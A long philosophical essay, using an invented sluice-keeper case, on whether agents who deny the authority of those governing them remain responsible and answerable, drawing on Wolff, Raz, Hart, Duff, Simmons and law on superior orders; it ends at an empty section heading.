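# Responsibility of agents that reject the legitimacy of the rules governing them

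## Authority, legitimacy and the senses of responsibility

States, courts, employers and other bodies make rules and hold people responsible for breaking them. Some of those people deny that the body ever had a right to make rules for them. An anarchist denies that any state has this right, a conquered population denies that its conqueror has it, and occasionally a defendant denies that the court trying him has it. Is such an agent still responsible for what it does? If so, to whom must it answer, and is it responsible only for the effects it foresaw? Writers on political authority, legal philosophers, Kant and many judges have dealt with parts of this problem. They do not all use "authority", "legitimacy" or "responsible" in the same sense, so the definitions have to come first.

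An overseer is any person or body that makes or enforces the rules that govern an agent, such as a state, a court or an employer.

### The sluice case

A woman keeps a sluice, a gate that holds back a river or lets it run into the channels beside it. A river board issues orders about water for the whole valley, but the keeper denies that it has any right to rule the valley. The board has ordered her to keep the sluice shut. She opens it because farms further down have gone dry, knowing that this will flood a neighbour's field. The field floods. A surveyor also drowns while working in the culvert below the gate, a covered channel that is usually empty. The keeper did not know the surveyor was there.

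Her act has three effects. She wanted the water to reach the farms. She foresaw that the field would flood, though she did not want it to. The death was unforeseen, but it was unforeseeable only if no reasonable person in her place would have expected it. A reasonable keeper would have checked the culvert if surveyors go into it every spring, but perhaps not if nobody has been down there in twenty years.

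The story leaves three other facts open, and a good deal turns on how one fills them in.

Does the board have authority over the valley? The keeper thinks not, but her thinking so does not settle it.

The board's order may only repeat a duty that she already has, since flooding a neighbour's field seems wrong no matter who governs the valley, or whether anyone does. An independent wrong is an act that is wrong whether or not a rule-maker forbids it, and killing is the clearest example. A rule-made wrong is an act that is wrong, if it is wrong at all, only because a rule forbids it. Driving at 60 miles an hour on an empty, safe road with a limit of 55 would be a rule-made wrong. So would opening the sluice on a Monday, if the water harmed nobody and the board had merely chosen Tuesday as the day for opening sluices.

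Whether the board has authority does not settle whether her view of it is reasonable, because a view can be reasonable but false, or true but held for silly reasons. She may have read the board's charter and found that its members appointed themselves, or she may have relied only on a grudge against the chairman.

### Authority, power and advice

Authority is a right to give directives that others have a duty to obey because the authority gave them. This is close to the definition in *The Conflict Between Authority and Autonomy*, an extract from the American philosopher Robert Paul Wolff's book *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970). Wolff defines authority as the right to command and, with it, the right to be obeyed. Power is only the ability to make people comply, by force or the threat of it. A man who hands his wallet to a thief at gunpoint grants that the thief has power over him, but doesn't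 think that the thief has a right to the money or that he has a duty to give it. Most people see taxes differently, even people who dodge them. Wolff remarks that tax dodgers talk of cheating the government, while nobody talks of cheating a thief.

The river board may have great power over the keeper. It can send men to padlock the gate, for example, but being able to do so is not evidence that it has or lacks authority.

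Authority also differs from good advice. Suppose the board's letter explains that the field will flood, and the keeper leaves the gate shut because she sees that this is true and that it matters. On Wolff's account she has not obeyed anyone, since to obey is to do what someone says "because he tells you to do it". The letter made her aware of a duty, as a friend or her own conscience might have. In Wolff's harder case, the captain of a sinking ship is giving orders for the lifeboats and everyone else is following them. A passenger may decide to do as the captain says, because confusion would lead to deaths, without acknowledging that the captain has any authority. He would do the same if another passenger had started shouting orders and people had listened.

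Experts have a different kind of authority. A doctor's diagnosis is a reason to believe something, whereas a directive is meant to be a reason to do something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004, revised 2025) calls these theoretical and practical authority. If the board employs the best hydrologist in the country, the keeper has reason to believe its flood forecasts, but that expertise does not by itself oblige her to do what the board tells her.

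Most theorists describe the reason that a practical authority gives as content-independent, meaning that its force comes from the source of the directive and not from the merits of the act. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz adds that an authoritative directive excludes certain competing reasons, which the subject is then no longer to weigh for herself. How many it excludes depends on the scope of the authority. A workplace manager's instruction may rule out the objection that another task would be more efficient, but it need not rule out the objection that the task is dangerous or immoral. A 1973 remark by Friedman, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Obligation and Authority* (2003), shows why the source has to matter. If people could recognise an authoritative statement only by judging whether its content deserved acceptance, authority would be no different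 from advice.

Some philosophers use "political authority" for less than the definition above requires. In the weakest use, a state has authority if it is justified in issuing and enforcing directives, even if nobody has a duty to comply. In a stronger use, it has the power to create duties by issuing directives. In the strongest, it has that justification, that power and a right to rule that its subjects have a duty to respect. Someone might hold that the river board is justified in padlocking the gate but that the keeper does no wrong in ignoring its letter. On that view, the board would lack authority in the sense defined here, because that sense includes the duty to obey.

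### Legitimacy and legal validity

Legitimacy is the moral standing of a ruler or institution to rule. Many social scientists, following Max Weber, instead call a government legitimate when the people under it by and large accept it as legitimate. Political philosophers usually call that de facto authority. The difference matters here because rejection by the keeper, or even by the whole valley, would more or less automatically reduce the board's legitimacy in Weber's sense, but whether it would affect the board's moral standing is open to argument.

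Legal validity is a property of rules. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart held that a legal duty is legally valid when it passes its own system's tests for law, and morally valid only if there are sound moral reasons to comply with it. A rule can therefore be legally valid without being morally valid. Even the natural law tradition, which ties law closely to morality, has room for such rules. John Finnis's version, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Law* presents it, allows that an unjust law can be legally valid, though it does not oblige anyone in the fullest sense.

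The river board's order can be legally valid even if the board lacks legitimacy. Suppose a statute gives the board control of every sluice, enough members attended the meeting, and the board posted its order in the proper form. The order is then valid in law, but if an occupying army imposed the statute, the board may have no legitimacy. Conversely, a board with every moral right to govern the river may issue an order that is legally void because the meeting was one member short of a quorum.

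Philosophers disagree about how legitimacy bears on the duty to obey. Ronald Dworkin thought that a state could hardly be justified in a general policy of enforcing its law unless the law was, in general, a source of genuine obligations. Others argue that legitimacy must come before any duty to obey, since nobody could owe obedience to an illegitimate regime. For the definitions, it is enough to separate the question of what justifies coercion from the question of what, if anything, gives people a duty to obey.

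### Five things an agent may reject

"I don't accept this" can mean several things in the mouth of someone facing a rule. The sluice-keeper could mean any of the following.

She might object to the content of one rule, saying that the order is bad and that the board should have considered the dry farms. She can still accept that the board may give orders, and even think that she ought to follow this one, like citizens who grumble about a tax but pay it. A related objection is that the order falls outside what the board may regulate, as when a manager tells an employee how to spend the weekend. This objection does not challenge the board's authority within its proper limits.

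In the case as told, the keeper rejects the river board's right to rule, and she can do so without finding fault with anything it orders. An example from Lea Brilmayer shows how little this objection depends on the content of an order. At a company board meeting, the chairman proposes a date for the next meeting and asks for objections. No one speaks, and everyone is taken to have agreed. If a window washer swung in through the window and made the same proposal, the members' silence would commit them to nothing, because the window washer has no authority to put the question. The keeper thinks the river board likewise has no authority over her. She may still believe that some other body, with the valley's consent, could govern the river perfectly well.

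Or she may accept the law and its makers but reject this court's jurisdiction, that is, its legal power to decide her case. *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility* (Gardner 2008) discusses Joel Feinberg's comparison with a police chief, who cannot marry people even if he recites the ceremony perfectly, because the law gives his words no effect. Similarly, a judge's ruling has no legal effect without jurisdiction, even if the judge is fair and the law is good. The keeper might still agree to be tried in the county court.

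Philosophical anarchists reject all political authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anarchism* (2017) distinguishes a priori from a posteriori versions of this position. A priori anarchists hold that no state could be legitimate. Wolff is the usual example, since he sees a conflict between anyone's right to command and each person's duty to decide for herself what she ought to do. A posteriori anarchists hold that a state could be legitimate but that few or no existing states are. Neither kind of anarchist has to be a revolutionary. A. John Simmons, who defends a posteriori anarchism, says that the illegitimacy of states creates no strong moral imperative to oppose or abolish them. Wolff's anarchist treats his own government as a tourist treats the government of a country he is visiting. He may obey its laws out of prudence or for the sake of good order, but not because they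 are the laws.

Last, an agent may reject morality itself. Some anarchists deny that there are any moral requirements, or at least that these have a single source. A keeper of this kind would question the board's order and also ask why the neighbour's field should count for anything. Wolff's anarchist, by contrast, accepts that moral constraints apply to him and insists only on judging for himself what they are. People often take "I recognise no authority" as a rejection of morality, though the speaker may not have meant that.

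### Hart's senses of responsibility

Hart distinguished the uses of the word "responsible" in a 1967 article, which he reprinted the next year in *Punishment and Responsibility*. He began with a story about a drunken sea captain, written to include as many of these uses as possible. Karin Boxer analyzes the story sentence by sentence in her chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*.

Hart describes a ship's captain who was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew. On his last voyage he was drunk every night, and he was responsible for the loss of the ship with everyone else aboard. He was rumoured to be insane, but the doctors thought him responsible for his actions. He always maintained that the winter storms were responsible. A criminal court found him responsible for negligence, and a civil court found him responsible for the loss of life and property. Hart adds that he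 is morally responsible for many deaths.

The first of these is role responsibility, the duties that come with a post or a task. Hart used "role" loosely. If two friends on a climbing trip agree that one will look after the food and the other the maps, each has a responsibility of this kind. A soldier ordered to pick up one piece of litter has a duty, but it would be strange to call the litter his responsibility. Hart guessed that the word suits duties that are fairly complex and need attention over some time. Looking after a sluice would qualify. The source of such duties is a delicate matter for someone who rejects her overseer. Peter Cane, in *Role Responsibility* (2016), argues that the responsibilities of public office rest on authority and power, not on the officeholder's physical and mental capacities.

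To be causally responsible for something is to have brought it about, which weather can do as well as people. The captain used this sense when he blamed the storms. Hart noticed that the tense of the verb helps to mark it. When we speak of a living person, "she was responsible for the flood" reports a cause, while "she is responsible for the flood" means that she has something to bear because of it. The keeper was causally responsible for the flooded field and, through the water, for the surveyor's death.

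The doctors were asked about capacity responsibility. A person has it if she can understand what law or morality requires, reason about it, and control what she does accordingly. It comes in degrees, and illness can impair it without removing it. Nothing in the sluice case suggests that the keeper lacks it. She worked out what the water would do to the farms and the field, and acted on her conclusion.

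The courts' findings and Hart's moral verdict at the end are about liability responsibility, meaning whether the captain meets the conditions for being punished, having to pay compensation or, in the moral case, being blamed.

In the story, Hart also says that the captain behaved irresponsibly and was not a responsible person, meaning that he did not take his duties seriously. Boxer thinks that Hart was wrong to classify this sense as role responsibility, and Nicole Vincent, whose work Philosophical Disquisitions (2011) summarises, treats it separately, as virtue responsibility. Vincent also adds outcome responsibility, the attribution of a particular result to a particular person. Causation alone cannot justify this attribution, because every result has many causes. The field flooded because the keeper opened the gate, but also because it had rained in the hills and because the field lies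 low. On Vincent's account, we are justified in picking out a person from among the causes only if she had a duty, something that she was supposed to see to.

### Basic responsibility, answerability, accountability and liability

Hart's capacity responsibility is close to what Gardner calls basic responsibility, the ability to explain one's conduct by one's reasons. Gardner thinks that Hart half understood this idea. The agent may offer a justification, claiming that the act was the right thing to do, or an excuse, admitting that it was not but claiming that she had good reason to be as frightened or confused as she was when she did it. Her explanation has to be intelligible as a reason, even if it is not a good or plausible one.

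Gardner illustrates the idea with a man who is hit and knocks over a bystander. In one version, the blow sends him flying into her. Gardner compares him to a fridge, with no reasons to give for the collision, unless he could have done something as he fell, such as shout a warning. In the other version, the blow enrages him, and he shoves the bystander because he takes her for his attacker. He can then answer the question "Why did you do that?", though poorly. The keeper can also answer that the farms were dry and that, in her opinion, it was none of the board's business.

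Basic responsibility differs from everything else in this section in two ways. No one can confer it or take it away, since a law declaring babies responsible would not give them any reasons to cite. It is also not owed to anybody, so even a person alone on an island has it.

An agent is answerable when a particular person or body has the right to demand that it explain what it did. Duff's *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009) gives the standard illustration. You find your parked car badly damaged, and I tell you that I drove into it. It would be too early to blame me, because I may have swerved to miss a small boy, or my steering may have failed even though I look after my car. But you may expect me to tell you what happened, and if I shrug and walk off you may criticise me for that alone. I owe you the account because the car is yours. Gardner and Duff disagree about how much depends on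 who is asking, but both distinguish being able to explain oneself from owing someone an explanation. The right to call a particular person to account, or to blame her, is called standing, and its holder can lose it by his own conduct.

A person can be answerable for something without being at fault. In another of Duff's examples, a child running down the hall knocks a visitor into a valuable Ming vase, which breaks. The visitor helped cause the breakage and is not to blame for it, but he still has to explain what happened. If he had been unconscious at the time, he would be denying responsibility altogether by saying so, rather than offering a justification or an excuse.

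Accountability is answerability with consequences. Others may rightfully demand an explanation from an accountable person and, if she has no good answer, blame or sanction her. The treasurer of a club is accountable to its members, who may ask to see the books and may remove her if she cannot explain where the money went. Gardner notes that writers sometimes use "accountability" for any case in which one person owes another an explanation, which would make it cover answerability too.

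A person becomes liable to punishment, or to a duty to compensate, after someone has heard her answer and judged it inadequate. If I damaged your car by swerving to avoid a snail, you may believe my explanation and still require me to pay for the repair. Duff finds the same order in a criminal trial. The defendant has something to answer for only after the prosecution has proved that he committed the offence, for instance that he wounded someone on purpose. He may still avoid conviction by showing that he acted in self-defence or under threat of death.

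Lawyers also use "liability" more widely. An insurer may be liable for storm damage to a house, though nobody did anything wrong, and an employer may be liable for an employee's wrong. The sluice case involves the narrower sense, which applies separately to each effect. The keeper might be liable to her neighbour for the field but to no one for the surveyor's death, or the reverse. Either finding would leave open whether the river board was the right body to hear her answer.

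## Whether denying authority cancels responsibility

Suppose the sluice-keeper is right about the river board. It has men, padlocks and a charter, but no authority over the valley. When its officers come to ask about the flooded field and the dead surveyor, she might give them this argument:

1. A person is responsible only for breaches of duty.
2. The duties that bear on what I did exist only if the board has authority.
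3. The board has no authority.
4. So I am responsible for nothing that happened.

The reasoning is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. The keeper's claim that the board lacks authority can be granted for now, but her argument fails if that claim is false, even if she believes it and her mistake deserves some allowance. Her assumptions about duty and responsibility are the problem.

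### Wrongs that need no rule-maker

Several of the keeper's duties never depended on the board. Simmons, in *Political Obligation and Authority*, distinguishes such duties from political obligations, which require people to obey the law because it is the law. Someone who refrains from murder because murder is wrong is not fulfilling a political obligation, even though the law also forbids murder. Neither is someone who refrains from theft because she promised her mother not to steal. Simmons makes this point to define his subject, but it also counts against the keeper, because the duty not to murder and the duty to keep the promise would remain even if every political obligation vanished.

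The keeper's duty to her neighbour would also remain if the board had no legitimate authority. His complaint is that she flooded his crops, and he could make it even if the board had never existed. The surveyor's complaint doesn't depend on the board either, because anyone who releases a large amount of water into a channel has some duty to consider who might be in it. Whether she breached that duty depends on what a reasonable keeper would have expected to find in the culvert, not on how the board's members got their seats. Under Kant's rule that the bad consequences of a wrongful act fall to the wrongdoer, her responsibility would also depend heavily on whether flooding the field was wrong in itself.

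The keeper could object that the field belongs to the neighbour only because of rules about land, and that if the same illegitimate body made those rules, perhaps the flood wronged nobody. This objection has some force against charges of theft or trespass, where the wrong consists largely in ignoring a title. It has much less force here, because the neighbour had ploughed and sowed the field and was going to live on what it produced, so the flood harmed him whether or not his deed was in order. It has no force in the surveyor's case, because nobody needs a title to his own life.

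She could save the premise by denying that there are any moral duties, as some anarchists do. But the board's lack of authority would then be irrelevant, since she would owe her neighbour nothing even if the board had authority. She would also lose her complaint against the board, because if nobody has duties, the board does no wrong by padlocking her gate.

### Responsibility for acts that are not wrong

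The other assumption, that people are responsible only for breaches of duty, is false in the keeper's own case. The farms further down the valley have water because she opened the gate, so she can truthfully say that she saved their crops, and she breached no duty to those farmers by doing it. She can hardly take credit for that and still claim that she is responsible only for her breaches of duty.

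People can also ask an agent about an act without first knowing whether it was wrong. Gardner's basic responsibility requires only that the agent can explain what she did by her reasons. Duff's driver owes the owner of the damaged car an explanation while it is still unclear whether he did anything wrong. The keeper gives this kind of explanation when she tells the board's officers "you had no right to give me orders", because that is one of her reasons for opening the gate. To deny responsibility altogether, she would have to say something else, such as that she had fainted and fallen on the lever.

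The assumption is much more plausible as a claim about blame. Most people would agree that nobody should blame or punish a person who has breached no duty. If the keeper replaces "responsible" with "liable to blame" and limits her claim about duties to those that only an authority could create, her argument becomes sound but supports a narrower conclusion, that she is not to blame for breaching duties that only the board's authority could have given her.

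If the board has no authority, defying it is not wrong in itself. Suppose she opens the sluice on a Monday although the board has chosen Tuesday, and the water harms nobody. If nothing else made Monday a bad day, she has done nothing wrong. The act is still hers and she can still explain why she did it, but she is not to blame for it. In the case of the field, she is still morally to blame for flooding her neighbour's crops, but not for defying the board. A judge would have no moral ground for giving her a heavier penalty because of her defiance. She may still be legally liable, because the order may be valid law and a court may fine her for breaching it.

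Simmons lists everyday choices affected by the question of political obligation, including speeding, driving drunk, cheating on taxes, evading jury duty and failing to register for the draft. Someone who thinks the state has no authority has to judge each one separately. Driving drunk endangers people under any government or none. Failing to register for the draft seems wrong only because the law requires registration, at least in peacetime. Whether speeding is wrong apart from the law depends on the road. Cheating on taxes is harder to judge, because a state with no right to rule presumably has no right to the money, but withholding it may close a hospital.

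### Rules on which other people rely

Driving on the right is wrong where everyone drives on the left, but neither side was wrong before anyone had chosen one. The rule appears to have created the wrong, so one might infer that whoever made the rule had authority after all.

But the duty not to drive into people needs no legislator. The rule to keep left changed the facts, because other drivers now expect nobody to come towards them on their side. The duty to keep left would be the same if the habit had grown up without legislation, or if a usurper had decreed it. It would disappear if everyone ignored the decree and drove on the right. *Against Raz on authority, autonomy, and rationality* (2019) similarly argues that the need to solve coordination problems, in which people need to fit their actions together, does not imply a need for legitimate authority of the kind Joseph Raz describes.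 In *Anscombe, Anarchism, and Authority* (2009), an essay on the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, Gopal Sreenivasan argues that a state does not exercise genuine political authority if its actions merely leave people with new obligations as a side effect.

The board's timetable can work in the same way. Suppose that the farmers have learned it and graze their cattle on the low meadows every day except Tuesday. If the keeper opens the gate on a Monday and the cattle drown, she cannot excuse herself by saying that the board had no right to issue the timetable. She owed the farmers some care even if she had no duty to obey the board. She could also have foreseen the drowning by reading the timetable, which shows when the cattle would be on the meadows, and this would still be true if she had thrown it away unread because she thought it worthless.

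Still, reliance gives the board much less than authority would. It supports only those rules that people actually follow and plan around, and the duty is owed to those people. A conqueror's curfew creates little duty of this kind, since hardly anyone except the patrols plans an evening on the assumption that everyone else is indoors. David Hume went further and, on Simmons's account, held that social necessity could explain both the authority of governments and the duty of allegiance without a contract. He put that duty on the same footing as others that depend on beneficial conventions. The keeper can accept this reasoning for the rule about which side of the road to use and still question whether the rule about Tuesdays is necessary.

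### Wolff on choosing and taking responsibility

If Wolff's 1970 argument is sound, the keeper's premise about the board is true, because no state or board could have authority over anyone. But his argument starts from the claim that people are responsible for what they do, which is a problem for her position.

From this assumption, Wolff infers, as Kant did, that people can in some sense choose how they act. Being able to choose makes a person responsible, but that person may still neglect to take responsibility. Taking responsibility means trying to find out what one ought to do, which involves acquiring knowledge, examining one's motives, predicting results and criticising principles. A person may do all this and still act wrongly.

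Wolff argues that because adults have free will and can reason about their choices, they have a continuing obligation to do so. In his view, we can require children, who reason a little, to take a corresponding degree of responsibility, while the insane have none because they lack free will.

Wolff holds that everyone has an obligation to take full responsibility for their actions. A person who does so is autonomous, because he gives laws to himself. He can learn about his duties from other people, but only by following their reasoning, as a mathematician follows a colleague's proof, and not by trusting them as one trusts an explorer's reports of unseen places. Obedience, in Wolff's sense, leaves the final decision to somebody else. It therefore conflicts with this obligation, so nobody can have a duty to obey as such. Since authority is a right to be obeyed, Wolff concludes that no state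 has it.

Denying authority need not change anyone's behaviour much. In Wolff's example, a passenger on a sinking ship follows the captain's orders only to prevent confusion. Wolff adds that an action may be desirable because the captain ordered it, which makes the order similar to a rule about which side of the road to drive on. But the passenger decided for himself to follow the captain, and he has to keep judging whether he should. If he can see that the captain is sending the boats onto rocks, he no longer has his reason to follow.

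Wolff acknowledges that most people forfeit their autonomy all the time by accepting someone else's commands without asking whether the commands are good or wise. They may do so on one subject, as patients do with a doctor, or for a fixed period, or on everything except a few acts, such as killing, that they refuse to perform. But Wolff thinks they cannot give up responsibility, because it comes from the capacity for choice, which they keep even after deciding to let others choose for them. They remain responsible even if they refuse to acknowledge it. Wolff agrees with Rousseau that nobody can become a slave by choice if this means that even slaves are morally responsible for their acts, but not if it means that nobody can voluntarily adopt a life of mindless obedience.

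Wolff's argument therefore supports the keeper's rejection of the board but undermines the use she wants to make of that rejection. A keeper who accepts the board's judgment about when to open the gate may reasonably leave some of the checking to the board, but one who insists on deciding for herself also takes on the checking, including finding out who might be in the culvert. If the board keeps the best record of the surveyors' visits, she has good reason to consult it, much as Wolff's responsible man listens to advice and judges for himself whether it is good.

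Few philosophers have accepted the whole argument of *In Defense of Anarchism* (Wolff 1970). In a preface added in 1998, Wolff recalls that every reviewer thought it fatally flawed, and that the only philosopher he knew to agree with him was a graduate student in Australia. The argument's weak point is its claim that people must always achieve the highest degree of autonomy possible, which is a stronger duty than taking responsibility for their actions. Wolff himself thinks it reasonable to trust a doctor, and even wonders whether it is ever reasonable to keep full autonomy in a world of technical expertise. In the original preface, he admitted that he had taken an entire ethical theory for granted. In the 1998 preface, he calls the duty of autonomy an indisputable premise, but also says that he had spent most of a lifetime looking for an a priori justification of the basic principles of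 morals and had not found one.

None of this helps the keeper. If the duty of autonomy is weaker than Wolff thought, the board may have authority after all. The claim that people stay responsible for what they choose does not depend on that duty.

### Raz on deferring to an authority

Raz tried to show that a person can submit to an authority without abandoning her own judgment. He called his theory the service conception because an authority has to serve the reasons its subjects already have. *The Service Conception* (Kirby, 2017) identifies three conditions that an authority must clearly meet.

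The main one is the normal justification condition, which requires that the subject would better follow the reasons that already apply to her by trying to follow the authority's directives than by not trying to. The independence condition limits this to matters on which it is better to act as those reasons require than to decide for oneself. A matchmaker might choose a better husband for the keeper than she would, but the keeper has good reason to choose for herself. The dependence condition requires the authority to base its directives on its own attempt to weigh the reasons that already apply to its subjects. A board that set water levels to please a mill owner who was paying it would fail this condition, even if the levels happened to suit the farms.

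Raz explains why she should defer, rather than treat the board's view as one consideration among several, with the example of an investor whose adviser knows more about shares than he does. If the investor only gives the advice some weight, he may improve on his own record, but he will still do less well than the adviser until he lets the adviser's judgment replace his own. In the case of the sluice, suppose the board's hydrologist is right nine times out of ten about whether the field will flood, the keeper is right seven times out of ten, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree in 34 cases out of 100, and the hydrologist will be right in 27 of these and the keeper in 7. Whenever she overrules him, the odds are almost four to one that she is making a mistake, unless she has some way of picking out the seven. On Raz's view, deferring in such a case is the right way to discharge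 one's responsibilities rather than an abdication of moral responsibility.

His answer to the anarchist, as Kirby quotes it, is that autonomy does not require a person to decide every issue on its merits. A person can also exercise autonomy wisely by recognising that on certain matters it is best to accept an authority. The keeper remains self-reliant because she uses her own judgment to decide whom to follow, just as she does when she decides to keep a promise or use a measuring instrument.

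Wolff's 1998 preface does not name Raz, but it suggests a reply to him. Wolff says there that a state's commands could be legitimate only if the people who owe obedience issued them collectively. The wisdom of the commands or the expertise of those who drafted them cannot make them legitimate. In the valley example, the reply would be that the hydrologist's record gives the keeper an excellent reason to do what he recommends but gives him no right to her compliance. Like the passenger on the sinking ship, she has chosen to follow a reliable guide and can stop if she finds a better one.

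This seems right about the "right to command", which does not obviously follow from being good at forecasting, but it is less convincing about how the keeper thinks. A person who has decided to let the hydrologist's figures settle the matter does not reconsider the merits every morning, and if she did, she would lose the benefit of deferring to him. Gur (2024), in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*, concludes that even if Raz's theory succeeds, it does not fully resolve the tension Wolff found. The person uses one aspect of her autonomy, her judgment about whom to follow, to suspend another, her judgment about what to do.

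Raz's theory also leaves it uncertain whether a body can have authority over someone who does not believe that it does. Kirby notes that in *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Raz requires an authority's legitimacy to be knowable to its subjects. If this means that subjects must actually have a reliable belief in its legitimacy, the keeper's sincere disbelief would be enough to deprive the board of authority over her. If it means only that a suitable inquiry would give her that belief, she could not escape the board's authority by refusing to inquire. Kirby finds support for both readings in Raz's work and argues that Raz has to choose, because requiring actual belief makes authority compatible with self-reliance but prevents a government from ruling people for their own good when they have false beliefs about what is good, which Raz also wants to allow.

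Wolff and Raz disagree about whether the keeper could have a duty to obey, but they agree that she is responsible for deciding whether to obey. She can defer well or badly, and *Anscombe, Anarchism, and Authority* illustrates the difference with two students who accept their professor's opinion that eating meat is wrong. Evan has followed the arguments, cannot tell which side is right, and thinks the professor is better placed to judge. Devan has not done the reading and defers out of laziness. Both are responsible for deferring, but only Devan has done anything to be ashamed of.

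### Complying with a state that has no authority

Raz's conditions probably give a state authority over some people on some matters, and Gur notes that Raz doubted there was a general obligation to obey the law. Simmons goes further and thinks existing states lack the authority they claim. But he does not conclude that people may do as they please, and his distinction between justification and legitimacy helps explain why.

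In *Justification and Legitimacy*, Simmons (1999) uses "justifying the state" to mean showing that some realistic kind of state is morally acceptable and better than having none. A particular state's legitimacy depends instead on its history with its own subjects. Simmons takes this idea from John Locke, who held that political power is legitimate only where people have freely consented to it, and only within the terms of their consent. A state can therefore be illegitimate even if it is of a kind well worth having. One of Simmons's examples, based on Robert Nozick's theory, is a minimal state that protects everyone in its territory and redistributes nothing, but that outsiders imposed by force.

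The river board might be like that. Its members appointed themselves, but they know about rivers, and there are fewer floods than before. On Simmons's view, the keeper has no duty to obey the board, but she still has every duty she would have had without it, and these often require exactly what the board orders. She should not flood the field or drown the cattle. She should also hesitate to damage an institution that keeps water out of other people's houses. Wolff similarly grants that the bad consequences of defying a government may far outweigh the indignity of submitting to it. The keeper also does not have to work for the board's abolition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a recent name for this position, Spafford's "state-tolerant anarchism".

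According to Wolff, a duty to obey is owed to the person in authority, not to those who benefit from the act. If the board has no authority, the keeper owes it to her neighbour, who benefits, to keep the gate shut. The board only happens to want the same thing, so it is a little misleading to say that she owes the board her compliance.

If the board has no right to rule, it is unclear what entitles it to stop the keeper. Simmons's discussion of Nozick suggests an answer. A state imposed by outsiders would have no greater right to enforce justice than a group of its subjects would. By the same reasoning, the board may padlock the gate to save the field, because the farmers could have done that themselves. It may not fine her for choosing a Monday, because the farmers could not have done so. The board's right to enforce is therefore narrower than the one most governments claim, but it still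 covers the wrongs that matter most, so the keeper has no immunity for those.

### Acting under orders

Another employee might accept the board's authority completely. The board tells him to open the gate, he sees the surveyor go into the culvert, and he opens it anyway because those are his orders. He too might deny all responsibility, on the ground that the act was not his because the board had the right to make the decision and command him. This is the reverse of the keeper's excuse, which is that the act was not a wrong because nobody had the right to command her.

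Wolff holds that a man who subjects himself to another's will remains responsible for what he does. *Anscombe, Anarchism, and Authority* explains why by looking at what it means to obey. A hiker named Anwar, whose father has told him to fast until sundown during Ramadan, forgets his lunch and goes hungry all day. He has done what his father wanted, but he has not obeyed, because he did not go without food on purpose. People obey intentionally, and they have to apply the order to the case in front of them. As Anscombe put it, "one can hardly escape being one's own pilot". An employee who carries out an order from the board is therefore still directing his own actions.

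People who obey may still feel that they are not responsible. Gur quotes Stanley Milgram, the psychologist known for his experiments on obedience, who thought that the most far-reaching consequence of submitting to authority was losing one's sense of responsibility. A person can lose that sense and still be responsible, and its loss is one reason obedience can be so dangerous.

After the Second World War, the charter of the Nuremberg tribunal, which tried leading Nazis, provided that superior orders would not free a defendant from responsibility, though the judges could impose a lighter sentence because of them. In 1950 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, restated the law of the charter and the judgment in seven principles. Under Principle IV, a person who acted on the orders of his government or of a superior is still responsible under international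 law if a "moral choice" was in fact possible for him.

The proviso allows for someone who had no real alternative, but not for someone who merely believed that he ought to obey, because he could have chosen otherwise. The orders are still relevant. A legitimate order can change what is right. If the board has to flood one field to save a town, for example, the employee would have a justification. If the board had assured him that the culvert was empty, he might have an excuse. In both cases he would be answering for his own act. The board's officials would also have to answer for theirs, since his responsibility does not reduce their own.

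It is harder to say when a moral choice is no longer possible. Dražen Erdemović, a soldier in the Bosnian Serb army, admitted to the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia that he had shot dozens of unarmed Muslim men and boys after the fall of Srebrenica in 1995. He said he had refused at first, and that his commander had told him to line up with the prisoners if he felt sorry for them. In 1997 the appeal judges held, by three votes to two, that such a threat could reduce a soldier's sentence for killing innocent people but could not be a complete defence. Antonio Cassese, who dissented, thought it might be a defence if the victims would have died whatever the soldier did.

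## To whom an agent must answer, and when an overseer loses the right to ask

A keeper who opens a river gate and floods a field is responsible for the flooding even if the river board has no authority over her, but she does not necessarily owe the board an explanation. If its officers ask why she opened the gate, she may have a good answer and still be entitled to refuse to give it. Whether she is entitled to refuse depends on whom the officers represent, what they are asking about, and perhaps what the board itself has done to the river.

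### Responsible for what, and to whom

The legal philosopher Antony Duff thinks that a person who is responsible for something is always responsible to somebody, who may ask her about it. In *Who is Responsible, for What, to Whom?* (2005), he says that this may be an individual, a group or an institution. What people may ask one another about depends on whether they ask as friends, colleagues, believers or citizens. A university teacher has to answer to her students and colleagues for her teaching, but not for her politics or religion unless these affect her work. A member of a religious community may have to answer to a priest and to other believers for her thoughts as well as her actions.

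"It's none of your business" can therefore be a fair reply even from someone who has behaved badly. The keeper owes her neighbour an explanation for the field and the surveyor's family an explanation for the death, but she does not owe the family an explanation for the field. A man in another country who reads about the flood in a newspaper may write to ask why she did it, but she does not have to reply.

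What a person must answer for depends partly on what was already her job. English law makes school attendance the parents' concern, so it holds them responsible when a child plays truant. The rule is rather harsh, since a mother cannot defend herself by showing that she told the child to go to school and punished him for staying away. Likewise, nobody could ask the keeper why she failed to check the culvert unless watching for people in the water was in some sense her job.

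Duff's distinction between responsibility and liability bears on the surveyor's death. Many philosophers hold that people are responsible only for results they foresaw or should have foreseen. Duff thinks this is a condition of liability, and that people are responsible for much more. If I damage your property in a way that no reasonable care would have prevented, I should still apologise for damaging it, which is different from saying I am sorry that it got damaged. I also had a reason not to do what I did, although I was unaware of it.

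Duff considers the objection that someone who pleads that she could not have known does not seem to be answering for the damage, since she is not giving her reasons for causing it. Similarly, a man who meets a burglary charge with an alibi is not answering for anything he did. Duff replies that the person who caused the damage does have an action to explain. She can say what she was doing on purpose and show how the damage came about as a part of it that she had not noticed.

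On this view, the keeper has to answer to the surveyor's family even if the death was unforeseeable. She might answer them completely by saying, "I opened the gate for the farms, and nobody had been down there in twenty years," and they would then have no ground to blame her. But she would be wrong to treat their question as none of their business.

A criminal court usually has to wait longer than the family before it can demand an answer, because the prosecution must first prove some fault. Duff describes exceptions in *Legal and Moral Responsibility*. For example, under the British Food Safety Act 1990, once the prosecution proves that a shopkeeper sold unsafe food, she has to show that she took all reasonable precautions.

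### Why criminals answer to their fellow citizens

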